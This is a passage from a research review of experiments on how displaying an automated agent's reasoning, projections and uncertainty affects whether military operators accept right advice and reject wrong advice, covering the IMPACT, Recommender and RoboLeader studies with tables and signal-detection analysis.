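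The robot's confusion of crawling with taking cover would be a good way to test a worn display. Participants in the third experiment could see the robot go the wrong way, so they hardly needed icons to recognize its mistake. Researchers could instead display "squad taking cover" a few seconds before the robot moves and give soldiers a button to stop it. They could then count the wrong moves soldiers stopped in time and the correct moves they stopped by mistake, and compare the results with those of soldiers who had the button but no display.

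## Choosing between an agent's plans for several vehicles: the IMPACT experiments

In the experiments for IMPACT, the project on defending a base with several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, participants had to accept or reject an agent's plan for each mission, whereas those in the squad robot experiments only watched. Some of the plans were wrong, so the researchers could count hits (correct plans accepted) and correct rejections (wrong plans rejected).

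Barnes and colleagues describe how the full system should work at a coastal base. When something suspicious happens near the shore, a base defence coordinator suggests a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre. A play might call for two aircraft and a ground vehicle to scout a road. The agent then chooses the vehicles and sensors and works out the routes. The operator can adjust the plan or pick another.

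The experiments used a simplified version of IMPACT. The researchers simulated the agent so that they could quickly change what it displayed, and participants chose between two finished plans.

### A mission with two plans

Each participant supervised two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before a mission, they tracked the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, which might be patrol reports, vehicle updates or information from the commander. According to Bhaskara, only two of the four were relevant. Participants then received the mission objective, and the agent offered a recommended plan A and a backup plan B. They had to compare the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan.

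Plan A was better in five of the eight missions. In the other three, plan B was better because of the commander's instructions or new intelligence, which the agent did not have. Suppose the agent recommends its fastest aircraft to search for an intruder, but the commander has just reported a second intruder nearby and asked for the widest possible coverage. Plan B, which uses a slower aircraft with a better camera, is now the right choice. The agent's calculations were correct for the situation before the commander's message.

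### What each display added

The first experiment used three displays. The basic one showed the plans on a map with a short label, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The second added the agent's reasoning. A text box described how factors such as speed, coverage and the environment had influenced the recommendation, and a pie chart showed each factor's part in the decision by the size and colour of its wedge.

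The third display also showed uncertainty by making some wedges and vehicle icons transparent. The text gave the reason, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

For a follow-up experiment, the researchers moved this information to a separate area below the map and replaced the pie chart with sliding bars for time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Even the simplest display included the agent's reasoning, showing how much weight the agent gave each factor and listing the strengths of the vehicles in both plans. The next display added projections, with bars for how well each plan would do on each factor and a sentence about, for example, which vehicle would arrive first. The fullest display also listed a piece of information the agent lacked and the assumption it had made instead. In one mission, the agent had no information about how long a search would take and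 assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly.

An assumption is more useful than a bare warning because the operator can compare the assumption with the messages. If a patrol has just seen the man run into thick woods, the operator has a reason to doubt the plan. A warning that fog may affect speed is less useful because it omits the speed the agent used in its calculations.

### The first experiment

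In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant completed eight missions with each display. The first two rows of the table use rates from Bhaskara's review. The other rows are calculated from those rates, based on five right and three wrong recommendations per display. The sensitivity figures are approximate because they come from group averages.

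| | Basic plan | Plus reasoning | Plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct decisions out of 8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Recommendations accepted out of 8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

An operator who accepted every recommendation would have made five correct decisions out of eight. Participants beat that by only about half a decision with the basic display and by almost two with the fullest.

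The agent's reasoning helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding uncertainty information helped them reject a further 14% of the bad plans, while the two-point rise in accepted good plans was not significant. Bhaskara concludes that this information encouraged operators to question the agent. However, they did not reject more of the good plans, as they would have if they had simply become more suspicious, so they had become better at telling good plans from bad.

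Transparency changed which of the agent's recommendations participants accepted. They accepted about five out of eight with every display, so counting acceptances alone would not have revealed this effect.

The trust results are less clear. Mercado and colleagues used a version of the Jian questionnaire that asks separately about how the system gathers information, analyses it, makes decisions and carries them out. They examined the answers about analysing information and making decisions. Trust in the agent's analysis did not differ between the displays. They had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in the agent's decisions was higher with the fullest display than with the basic one, but the reasoning display did not differ significantly from either.

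These comparisons used only the ratings from each participant's first eight missions, so they compared different people, whereas the decision rates compared the same people using different displays. The agent was equally reliable throughout, so the experiment could not test the SAT model's prediction about trust in good and poor agents.

Workload and response time did not increase with transparency. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but increased response time and workload. Participants also found both fuller displays more usable than the basic one.

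The Army's summaries and Bhaskara's review describe the third display differently. Barnes and colleagues attribute the higher trust partly to "projected outcome information", and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the display as adding projections, including uncertainty. Bhaskara lists only statements and symbols of uncertainty as additions to the interface. The experiment is good evidence that this combination helped, but weak evidence that forecasts help.

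### The follow-up

The second experiment separated the effects of projections and uncertainty. College students used the three newer displays: one with the agent's reasoning, one that added projections, and one that added both projections and uncertainty. They made their best decisions with the third display, accepting significantly more of the right recommendations and rejecting significantly more of the wrong ones than with reasoning alone. According to Barnes and colleagues, the improvement was clearest in correct rejections, though correct acceptances followed the same trend.

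Barnes and colleagues conclude that uncertainty information improved performance. But the fullest display showed both projections and uncertainty in addition to the agent's reasoning, so either or both could have produced the improvement.

The second experiment also had no basic display, so it could not test whether showing the agent's reasoning helped. Within IMPACT, the evidence that it helps comes only from the first experiment. The second is therefore less of a replication than the Army's researchers suggest by calling it one. It did confirm that people can make better decisions when a display shows more than the agent's reasons, even with a different layout.

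Workload did not differ significantly, but participants took significantly longer to respond with the fullest display than with the reasoning display. They may have needed the extra time just to read, since each level added sentences about the plans.

Two Army summaries appear to contradict each other on trust, probably because they refer to different types of trust. Barnes and colleagues report no significant improvement in trust when the display included uncertainty, while *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose with transparency. Participants trusted the agent's analysis most when they saw its uncertainties, but trusted its suggestions most when they saw projections without uncertainties.

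Participants also rated the projection display as the most usable and the uncertainty display, with which they made their best decisions, as the least usable. A designer who chose between these displays by user preference would therefore have picked the wrong one for catching the agent's errors.

### Two experiments in several papers

*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a conference paper on the design of the interface, seems to be an early account of the follow-up. It reports flash tests (showing people a screen briefly to find out what they notice), a focus group and an experiment. When the interface showed uncertainty, performance and the use of key parts of the interface increased, but usability appeared to fall. These results match those of the follow-up.

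It is less clear which experiment the journal article reports. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes three conditions: basic information, basic information with reasoning, and both with uncertainties. These sound like the displays in the first experiment, but the results are those of the follow-up: better decisions, no significant increase in workload and slower responses. Mercado and colleagues found no slowing. The Army's 2018 review also listed the follow-up as a forthcoming paper by Stowers and colleagues.

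The 2020 article is therefore most likely the full report of the follow-up, with a loosely worded summary of its conditions. That leaves two IMPACT experiments on levels of transparency, and counting each publication separately would make the support for uncertainty displays look much stronger than it is.

### An agent that criticises and one that compliments

*Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2017), from the same research group, compared an agent that framed its messages critically with one that framed them as compliments, at different levels of transparency.

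Participants trusted the critical agent more and had a better opinion of it at every level of transparency. Tone had the largest effect when transparency was low, perhaps because participants who could see little of the agent's reasoning had little else to judge it by. A critical agent may also seem to have examined the plans more thoroughly.

The result is a reason to interpret trust ratings cautiously, since an operator who trusts one of two equally reliable agents more because of its tone has miscalibrated trust in at least one of them. Tone could also confound experiments on transparency, because a sentence about what the agent does not know adds information but also makes the agent sound more self-critical. Researchers could separate the two effects by describing the same uncertainties in neutral and self-critical wording.

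Tone appears to matter more at low transparency, but this finding is more tentative than the finding that tone matters at all, because showing that an effect varies between conditions takes more data than showing that it exists.

### How much the design favours transparency

The participants in the two main experiments were college students. The full IMPACT system is for trained military personnel, who might need less explanation because they already know which aircraft is fastest and what its camera can see. Or they might make better use of an explanation because they would spot a doubtful assumption more quickly. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

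There were also only three errors to catch per display. Each person completed 24 missions in all, compared with 150 in a later Australian experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. The small number of missions limits what the experiments can show about individuals, such as whether the fullest display helped everyone a little or a few people a lot.

A bigger problem is that the agent was wrong 37.5% of the time, which gave participants a strong reason to check every plan. Few armed forces would want an agent this unreliable, and operators would probably check a more reliable one less often.

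Even if operators kept checking, they would have to respond differently to a highly reliable agent. With the fullest display, they accepted 89% of right recommendations and rejected 81% of wrong ones. If they did the same with an agent that was right 95% of the time, they would make about 89 correct decisions in 100 missions, fewer than the 95 they would get by accepting everything. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, operators with the same ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones should accept recommendations much more readily. They would then make about 96 correct decisions but catch only about two of the agent's five errors. For an agent this reliable, a display like this is worthwhile mainly when accepting a bad plan is much worse than rejecting a good one.

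The agent's errors were also of a kind that transparency was likely to help participants catch. Every bad recommendation occurred because the agent lacked information that the participant had received. The display accurately showed how the agent had reached its recommendation, so participants could check its priorities against the latest messages. In the example of the second intruder, a large wedge for speed would show that the agent was still putting speed first.

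A fault in the agent's reasoning or data might leave no such mismatch. Suppose a software error doubles the agent's estimate of an aircraft's remaining fuel. The fuel bar would make plan A look safe, the explanation would list the aircraft's endurance as an advantage, and the projection would show the aircraft returning with plenty of fuel left. An operator with no independent fuel reading would have no reason to reject the plan, and the fuller display might make them more confident in it. Neither IMPACT experiment included errors of this kind.

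## Whether transparency helps operators reject wrong advice

In the first IMPACT experiment, participants rejected more of the agent's wrong plans when the display showed more information. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a longer series of experiments on a similar choice, using displays they designed in consultation with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Their participants usually accepted more correct advice when they could see more of the agent's reasoning, but they did not reliably reject more wrong advice, and in one experiment they rejected less.

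### One mission, worked through

In each mission, the participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. A decision aid called the Recommender presents its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B. A map shows each vehicle's path and its scores on three capabilities: time to destination, discoverability (how easily others could detect it) and fuel consumption. Lower scores are better. Each capability has a percentage weight that varies between missions.

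The map also has four symbols for environmental factors, such as rain or traffic. A symbol on a vehicle's path changes one of that vehicle's scores by the amount printed beside the symbol, and a symbol off both paths has no effect. To solve the problem by hand, the participant adjusts the scores, finds which vehicle is better on each capability, and picks the vehicle that is better on capabilities whose weights add up to more than half of the total.

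The weights and the 14-minute delay in the example below come from *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). The other numbers are invented.

| Capability | Weight | Ground vehicle | Aircraft | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20% | 30 | 18 + 14 (thunderstorm) = 32 | Ground vehicle |
| Discoverability | 40% | 50 | 35 | Aircraft |
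| Fuel | 40% | 40 + 10 (mud) = 50 | 46 | Aircraft |

The aircraft is the right choice because it does better on criteria that carry 80% of the weight. But if the Recommender doesn't account for the mud, it gives the ground vehicle a fuel score of 40, which beats the aircraft's 46. The ground vehicle then seems better on time and fuel, which together carry 60% of the weight, so the Recommender wrongly proposes it as Plan A.

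How easily the participant can catch this depends on the display:

- **Low transparency:** a table shows how much weight the Recommender gave each capability. It contains no trace of the mistake, so the participant has to do the whole calculation.
- **Medium transparency:** bars show the Recommender's final scores. The ground vehicle's fuel bar reads 40, but the participant has to add the 10 for mud to see that this is wrong.
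- **High transparency:** a symbol above each bar marks every factor that the Recommender counted, with the amount it added or subtracted. The thunderstorm symbol is above the aircraft's time bar. There is no mud symbol above the ground vehicle's fuel bar, although the map shows mud on its path.

The high-transparency graph also puts a green outline around the better bar for each capability, and in this case it outlines the ground vehicle's fuel bar. A participant who looks for missing symbols will catch the error, but one who counts green outlines will find that two of the three favour Plan A, which is the wrong answer.

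The Recommender can make a mistake and still give the right advice. Suppose it accounts for the mud but adds only 10 minutes for the thunderstorm instead of 14. It then estimates 28 minutes for the aircraft and wrongly rates it as the faster vehicle. The aircraft is still better on the other two capabilities, so sending it is the right choice. The researchers included missions like this so that participants could not simply choose Plan B whenever they noticed an error.

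### Early results: fewer rejections and less checking

In a 2017 review, Bhaskara warned that too much transparency might make operators perform worse, and an experiment that Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues published in 2021 supported the warning. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the advice, lowered their correct rejection rate and reduced their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong. The drop in sensitivity is the most worrying result. If participants had only become more inclined to agree, they would have missed more errors but also accepted more right advice.

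The experiment's results may have been more mixed than this summary suggests. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators made better decisions at higher transparency in a study of an agent called "the Recommender". If that is the same experiment, some increases in transparency probably helped and others did harm.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly measured how often participants checked the agent's advice. Participants could do this with a calculator, but paid a financial penalty for using it. The researchers also used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. When the risk was high, participants checked more often, reported a higher workload and rejected more of the wrong advice.

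Greater transparency made participants check less and did not make their decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues consider the reduction in checking a benefit. That is reasonable if the display already gave participants the information they would have got from the calculator, but not if they skipped the calculator because the display looked convincing. The first explanation fits somewhat better, since people who stop checking without getting the information elsewhere should make more mistakes. Still, the lack of a significant change in accuracy does not rule out a small loss.

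### A reliable agent and an unreliable one

Gegoff and colleagues asked whether transparency could offset the effect of an agent's reputation on how people treat its advice. People tend to reject too much advice from an agent that is often wrong and accept too much from one that is nearly always right. If they could see how the agent reached each recommendation, they might judge it on its merits.

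The researchers assigned 193 people to four groups, each combining medium or high transparency with an agent that was 65% or 90% reliable. Participants knew only that the agent was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. In each of 120 missions, they chose a plan and stated whether the agent's information was accurate, which gave them a reason to inspect it.

Participants had a lower hit rate with the less reliable agent when transparency was medium, but reliability made no significant difference when transparency was high. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency eliminated the extra disuse of the less reliable agent. However, they counted a hit only if the participant accepted the right plan and also judged the information correctly, so someone who accepted the right plan but overlooked a harmless error in the fuel score did not get a hit. Part of the improvement may therefore have come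 from noticing harmless errors rather than from rejecting less good advice.

The results for wrong advice were weaker. Transparency had no significant overall effect on how often participants rejected wrong advice, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.12). With high transparency, participants rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable agent but 65% from the more reliable one. The reported p-value for this difference, 0.02, matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. Participants with medium transparency rejected 67% of the more reliable agent's wrong advice, so the extra detail in high transparency gave no advantage with that agent.

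Tatasciore and colleagues later wrote that higher transparency had helped participants reject wrong advice from the less reliable agent. The 76% figure is weak evidence for this, but the original paper reports no significant improvement. The estimates for the more reliable agent are also rough, because each participant saw at most 12 wrong plans from it. The actual number may be lower because Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as unreliable if any of the agent's information was wrong, even if its plan was right.

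The experiment used two displays and two agents, so it could also test the SAT model's prediction that transparency widens the gap in trust between good and poor agents. Participants trusted the more reliable agent more, at 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. The gap was slightly larger with high transparency (1.27 standard deviations, compared with 1.07), but not significantly. Participants seem to have learned how far to trust each agent mainly from its record, which was easy because they received feedback after every mission.

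### Letting operators choose how much to see

People may skim details that appear automatically but read the ones they ask for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with a display that let participants choose low or high transparency for each mission. They compared it with displays fixed at low or high. The Recommender was right 80% of the time, so each set of 50 missions had ten wrong recommendations.

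In the first experiment, 73 students previewed the map and weights for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty, and then chose a level of transparency. In the second, 88 students had no preview. They began each mission with low transparency and could click for more at any time.

Participants chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though they could have had it every time without paying or waiting. In the first experiment, 12 people never chose it and four always did. In the second, 21 never chose it and 12 always did.

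Participants' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose the transparency level than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of correct advice when they could choose, 92% with fixed high transparency and 88% with fixed low transparency. They rejected wrong advice most often with low transparency and least often with fixed high transparency, but the differences were not significant.

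Participants asked for more detail on missions they found harder, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the agent is not necessarily wrong on the missions that people find hard. If a single capability carries 80% of the weight, the mission looks easy, and the operator may leave the details closed even if the agent has missed the one factor that matters. Operators would have to suspect that the advice is wrong before they would open the details for that reason.

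Difficulty is a better guide to whether advice is wrong when the agent makes more errors on the problems that operators also find hard. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports one experiment with ship-collision problems in which people followed an aid's advice less on harder problems, where the aid was less reliable and they trusted it less.

In Tatasciore's experiment, labelling a mission as high risk did not make participants request more detail or reject more wrong advice. This conflicts with Loft and colleagues' result, although both experiments used money to create the risk. One difference is that Loft's participants could buy a definite answer from a calculator, while Tatasciore's could only get a more detailed graph, which they still had to interpret.

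The low rate of requests may also be specific to this task. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles in which participants asked for the information on 68% of trials. Those participants were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and they decided faster.

### Six experiments combined

Fixed high transparency did not significantly increase participants' sensitivity in either 2025 experiment. The first experiment randomly mixed it with low transparency, and the second gave it its own block of missions. This result was unexpected because Tatasciore and colleagues had found a benefit before, so they combined the two experiments with four of their earlier ones that had also compared fixed low and high transparency.

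Across the six experiments, high transparency on average increased hits and sensitivity but not correct rejections. It also made participants more inclined to agree with the agent. The analysis gave more weight to more precise results and allowed the true effect to vary between experiments, so it is better evidence than any single experiment.

The combined result still leaves out some unfavourable evidence. Sensitivity rose in all four of the earlier experiments, so the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues cannot be one of them if sensitivity fell in it. All six experiments also come from one research group and use nearly the same task, so the combined result provides little evidence about other kinds of advice.

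In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the agent was right 75% of the time. Among the 64 participants who did not see how confident the agent was, high transparency raised the hit rate (right advice accepted) from 85% to 91% and the correct rejection rate (wrong advice rejected) from 72% to 73%. In 100 missions, that means about 82 correct decisions with low transparency and between 86 and 87 with high transparency. Roughly 95% of the gain came from accepting right advice.

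The stronger lean towards agreeing sounds worse than it is. Response bias, c, becomes more negative whenever hits rise and false acceptances stay the same. Using the group averages from the 2024 experiment:

Low transparency: c = −½[z(0.85) + z(0.28)] = −½(1.04 − 0.58) = −0.23

High transparency: c = −½[z(0.91) + z(0.27)] = −½(1.34 − 0.61) = −0.36

The measure shows a stronger bias towards accepting advice, even though participants accepted slightly less wrong advice. In signal detection terms, participants found right advice more convincing than before and wrong advice about as convincing.

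A stronger lean towards accepting the agent's advice was also appropriate, provided that both kinds of mistake were equally bad. For an agent that is right 75% of the time, the best threshold is then −0.61 at participants' average sensitivity with low transparency and −0.50 at their average sensitivity with high transparency. Their actual thresholds averaged −0.23 and −0.40, so they were too sceptical with both displays, but less so with high transparency.

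Practice may matter too. In the second 2025 experiment, participants' sensitivity did not differ between displays in the first block of missions, but in the last block it was higher with high transparency than with low. The comparison was between separate groups of about 30 people, but it suggests that short experiments may underestimate what a trained operator can do with a detailed display.

### The same information without the advice

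Most transparency experiments present an explanation together with a recommendation. If the recommendation stops people from thinking for themselves, a designer might do better to show the agent's calculations without its conclusion. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025).

Each student received no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount, and completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The bars and symbols were the same in both cases, and when there was no recommendation, students used them to make their own choice.

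In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, participants chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Those given extra information were more accurate than those without it when they had recommendations, but the information made no significant difference when they had none.

That conclusion is too strong. A significant effect in one condition and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ, and a direct test of the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). The experiment does not support the idea that extra information works better without a recommendation, or establish the opposite.

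After choosing a vehicle, participants with extra information judged whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. Gegoff and colleagues take this small difference as evidence that people examined the information more closely when they had no advice to follow. It is statistically significant, but the one-point gain without recommendations does not make up for the four-point drop in accuracy at choosing vehicles.

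However, the four points are an average over right and wrong advice. The agent recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions, so a recommendation could improve the average while making people do worse on the other 17.5%. A designer worried mainly about rare, serious errors would need to compare performance on just those missions with and without the advice.

### Why more information does not lead to more rejections

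Three explanations could account for these results, and they make different predictions about what greater transparency should do:

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automation bias:** people use the recommendation as a substitute for examining the evidence | More | Less | People should examine the same information better without a recommendation |
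| **Low value of checking:** people check only when it seems worth the effort | Depends on whether they check | More, if errors are common or costly enough | Checking should increase with risk and decrease with reliability |
| **Faster confirmation:** a clear display makes it easier to verify right advice | More | About the same | Acceptances should become faster, but rejections should not |

Automation bias best explains why correct rejections fell in the 2021 study. The 2024 experiment provides further evidence that advice pulls people towards a wrong answer. Participants who did not see the agent's confidence chose the right vehicle on 84% of practice missions without help, but on only 72% or 73% of missions where the agent gave wrong advice. The comparison is rough because the missions with wrong advice may have been harder. Still, a loss of 11 points is large for people who by then had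 more practice.

This shows that a recommendation can mislead people, but not that transparency makes the problem worse. In the combined analysis, correct rejections did not fall significantly as transparency increased. They should have fallen if a more detailed display only made the agent more persuasive.

The second explanation is that operators weigh the expected benefit of checking against the effort. Suppose a wrong choice loses ten points, a careful check prevents 80% of the wrong choices an operator would otherwise make, and the check takes effort worth one point. If the agent is wrong 35% of the time and the operator would otherwise accept everything, checking saves an average of 0.35 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.8 points, which is more than the effort. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves only 0.8 points and isn't worth the effort. Doubling the penalty for a wrong choice raises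 that saving to 1.6 points and makes checking worthwhile again.

Loft and colleagues' results fit this well, since people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when more money was at stake. The finding that people with high transparency caught fewer errors by the more reliable agent also fits. But reliability had no such effect with medium transparency, and neither rejections nor requests for detail increased with risk in the first 2025 experiment.

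*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports a test, using a similar task, of whether reminding operators to check advice helps them catch errors. When participants' trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make them more accurate, although greater transparency did. This is evidence against simple inattention as the reason operators miss errors. But operators may still skip checking because they think it isn't worth the effort, since a reminder doesn't make it any easier or more rewarding.

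Faster confirmation fits the combined analysis best. When the Recommender is right, the symbols on the graph usually match those on the map, so the participant can check them quickly and accept. When it is wrong, the participant has to notice a missing symbol or incorrect number, then work out whether the mistake changes which vehicle is better. The graph helps the participant notice the mistake but leaves them to redo the calculation. This would explain why hits and sensitivity rose, correct decisions became faster, and rejections stayed about the same, without assuming that participants became less careful.

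The researchers could test the explanation with their existing data by measuring separately how long operators took to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice. They could also compare advice that missed a factor with advice that miscalculated one. If a missing symbol is harder to notice than a wrong number, high transparency should help less when the advice missed a factor.

Highlighting any factor on a vehicle's path that the agent has not counted would improve the display, and it would be easy in this simulation, where the software has data on every factor. In the field, however, software that could identify the missing mud could usually have included it in the calculation, so the errors left for an operator to catch are mostly ones that the agent cannot flag.

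Which of these explanations applies may also depend on the person. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found that transparency made people more accurate if they had higher attention control, the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. It did not help people with lower attention control. The study may share some data with the experiment on 142 students, who also took a test of attention control, so it should not count as separate evidence that transparency works.

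It does suggest that some operators fail to use a detailed display because they cannot process it well enough, even when they are willing to check. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has also failed to offset the effects of time pressure and additional tasks, as this explanation would predict. A stronger incentive to check would do little for these operators, but a simpler display or more practice might help. Researchers could use eye tracking, or panels that stay covered until clicked, to distinguish them from operators who choose not to look. If an operator looks at the fuel bar and the mud on the map and still accepts the ground vehicle, the error isn't due to a lack of checking.

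## When extra reasoning information made convoy operators more complacent

In the Australian experiments, more detail usually had little effect on how much wrong advice people rejected. The effects were larger in the convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues, where a few words of explanation cut acceptance of wrong advice by almost two-thirds, but adding one more piece of information reversed most of that improvement.

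The agent in both experiments was RoboLeader, which the Army laboratory has also used in simulated surveillance and policing, according to Barnes and colleagues. Early results were mixed. In 2010, RoboLeader shortened missions, but operators found no more targets than they did without it. In 2013, giving it more autonomy sometimes made operators perform worse. Researchers could not tell whether those operators were complacent or knew too little to overrule the agent.

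### Three versions of one message

Each experiment had 60 participants, with 20 assigned to each of three versions of RoboLeader's messages. Over three missions, each participant judged 18 recommendations, of which 12 were right and six wrong. In the first experiment, the versions were:

- **No reason:** RoboLeader recommended a change of route without explaining it.
- **Reason:** it added a cause, such as "due to Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device).
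- **Reason and time:** it also added a time of report, such as "TOR: 1 [hr]", meaning that it had received the information an hour earlier.

These versions do not correspond to the three SAT levels, since they mainly vary Level 2, the agent's reasoning.

The ambiguous item was the time of report. Wright and colleagues included it to make operators think about the quality of the information. They told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of fog is probably out of date, while a bomb reported six hours ago could easily still be there. The number also did not indicate how confident RoboLeader was.

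### The first experiment: a reason helped and a time hurt

Participants in the first experiment had information about hazards on their current route but none about the proposed one.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right advice rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
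| Average decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Time taken to accept wrong advice | 8.0 s | 6.1 s | 7.9 s |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| Pupil diameter | 3.71 mm | 3.56 mm | 3.46 mm |
| Average fixation | 265 ms | 289 ms | 266 ms |
| Fixations per mission | 4,895 | 4,810 | 5,077 |

Participants who saw only the reason accepted wrong advice significantly less often than those who saw no reason (p = 0.001) or those who also saw the time (p = 0.016). They also made more correct decisions than the no-reason group, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053). A participant who accepted all the advice would have made 12 correct decisions.

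The averages don't show how sharply the people who saw the time were split. Six of the 20 made no mistakes, while the other 14 accepted an average of 3.8 of the six wrong recommendations. One would expect this if people had to guess what the time was for and some guessed better than others.

The people who saw only the reason made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader the least, significantly less than those who also saw the time. They also found it less usable than either of the other groups did. In the second IMPACT experiment, too, the display that led to the best decisions got the lowest usability rating.

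Overall workload did not differ significantly between groups. Neither did any of the eye-tracking measures, but Wright and colleagues had complete data for these from only 12 people per group. Larger pupils tend to accompany higher mental workload. Longer fixations, when the eye rests on one point, can indicate deeper thought, a harder search or daydreaming.

The group that accepted wrong advice least often also accepted it fastest, which would make its acceptances the most complacent if speed is a sign of complacency. Operators who saw the time took about eight seconds to accept wrong advice, almost exactly as long as they took to reject it. The timings therefore provide little evidence that the extra item made people hasty.

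### The second experiment: reasons made little difference

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the proposed route. Participants had one piece of information about their current route and two about the alternative. RoboLeader's reasons covered all three hazards and gave each a weight, for example high for a possible bomb, medium for a sniper and low for fog. The fullest version also gave a time for each.

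| | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right advice rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Average decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Time taken to accept wrong advice | 12.2 s | 14.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
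| Pupil diameter | 3.77 mm | 3.43 mm | 3.48 mm |
| Average fixation | 279 ms | 264 ms | 272 ms |
| Fixations per mission | 4,864 | 4,950 | 4,995 |

The differences in how often operators accepted wrong advice, rejected right advice and made correct decisions were not significant, nor were the differences in trust. Operators' pupils were smaller when RoboLeader gave reasons (p = 0.045), which suggests that the reasons may have reduced mental effort, but fixations did not differ.

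Participants accepted wrong advice less often than in the first experiment, but they also rejected correct advice about four times as often. Those who were given no reasons made slightly fewer correct decisions than the equivalent group in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues think that seeing two hazards on the proposed route and only one on the current route encouraged people to reject the change. The drop in accepted wrong advice is therefore poor evidence that people were judging RoboLeader more carefully.

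### Spatial ability, attention and complacency

Participants also took tests of spatial ability and working memory, and filled in questionnaires on their control of attention and potential for complacency. In the first experiment, people who were better at mentally rotating cubes made more correct decisions. Potential for complacency was not significantly related to trust, awareness or rejecting wrong advice.

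More traits predicted performance in the second experiment. People with a better sense of direction made more correct decisions, and those with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong advice. People who rated their control of attention highly also tended to make better decisions (p = 0.051).

People with high complacency potential rejected wrong advice less often (p = 0.008), but they also rejected correct advice more often and reported less trust in RoboLeader. Too much trust in the agent should have made them reject correct advice less often, so the questionnaire may have measured general difficulty with the task instead of a readiness to defer.

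Wright and colleagues report that complacency potential made a difference only when RoboLeader gave reasons. But their test of whether the effect of complacency potential varied between the versions was not significant, and one of the groups had only five people with low scores. They also tested several traits against many outcomes, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

Barnes and colleagues have stronger evidence when they point to traits that recur across RoboLeader studies, namely gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in one's control of attention. They conclude that training and decision aids should suit the individual. For the convoy task, this could mean giving people with a poor sense of direction more practice with the map, but the experiments did not test such training.

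### Why one more item could hurt

Wright and colleagues' explanation is that the time in the message made the advice ambiguous, and that people who were unsure deferred to the agent. Longer reading time is not a convincing alternative explanation, because the time added only a few characters to the message in the first experiment and the simulation paused once the participant acknowledged it.

A change in response bias is harder to dismiss. The averages in both experiments give these approximate values for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), where a negative c means a lean towards accepting:

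| | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| First experiment, c | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Second experiment, d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Second experiment, c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

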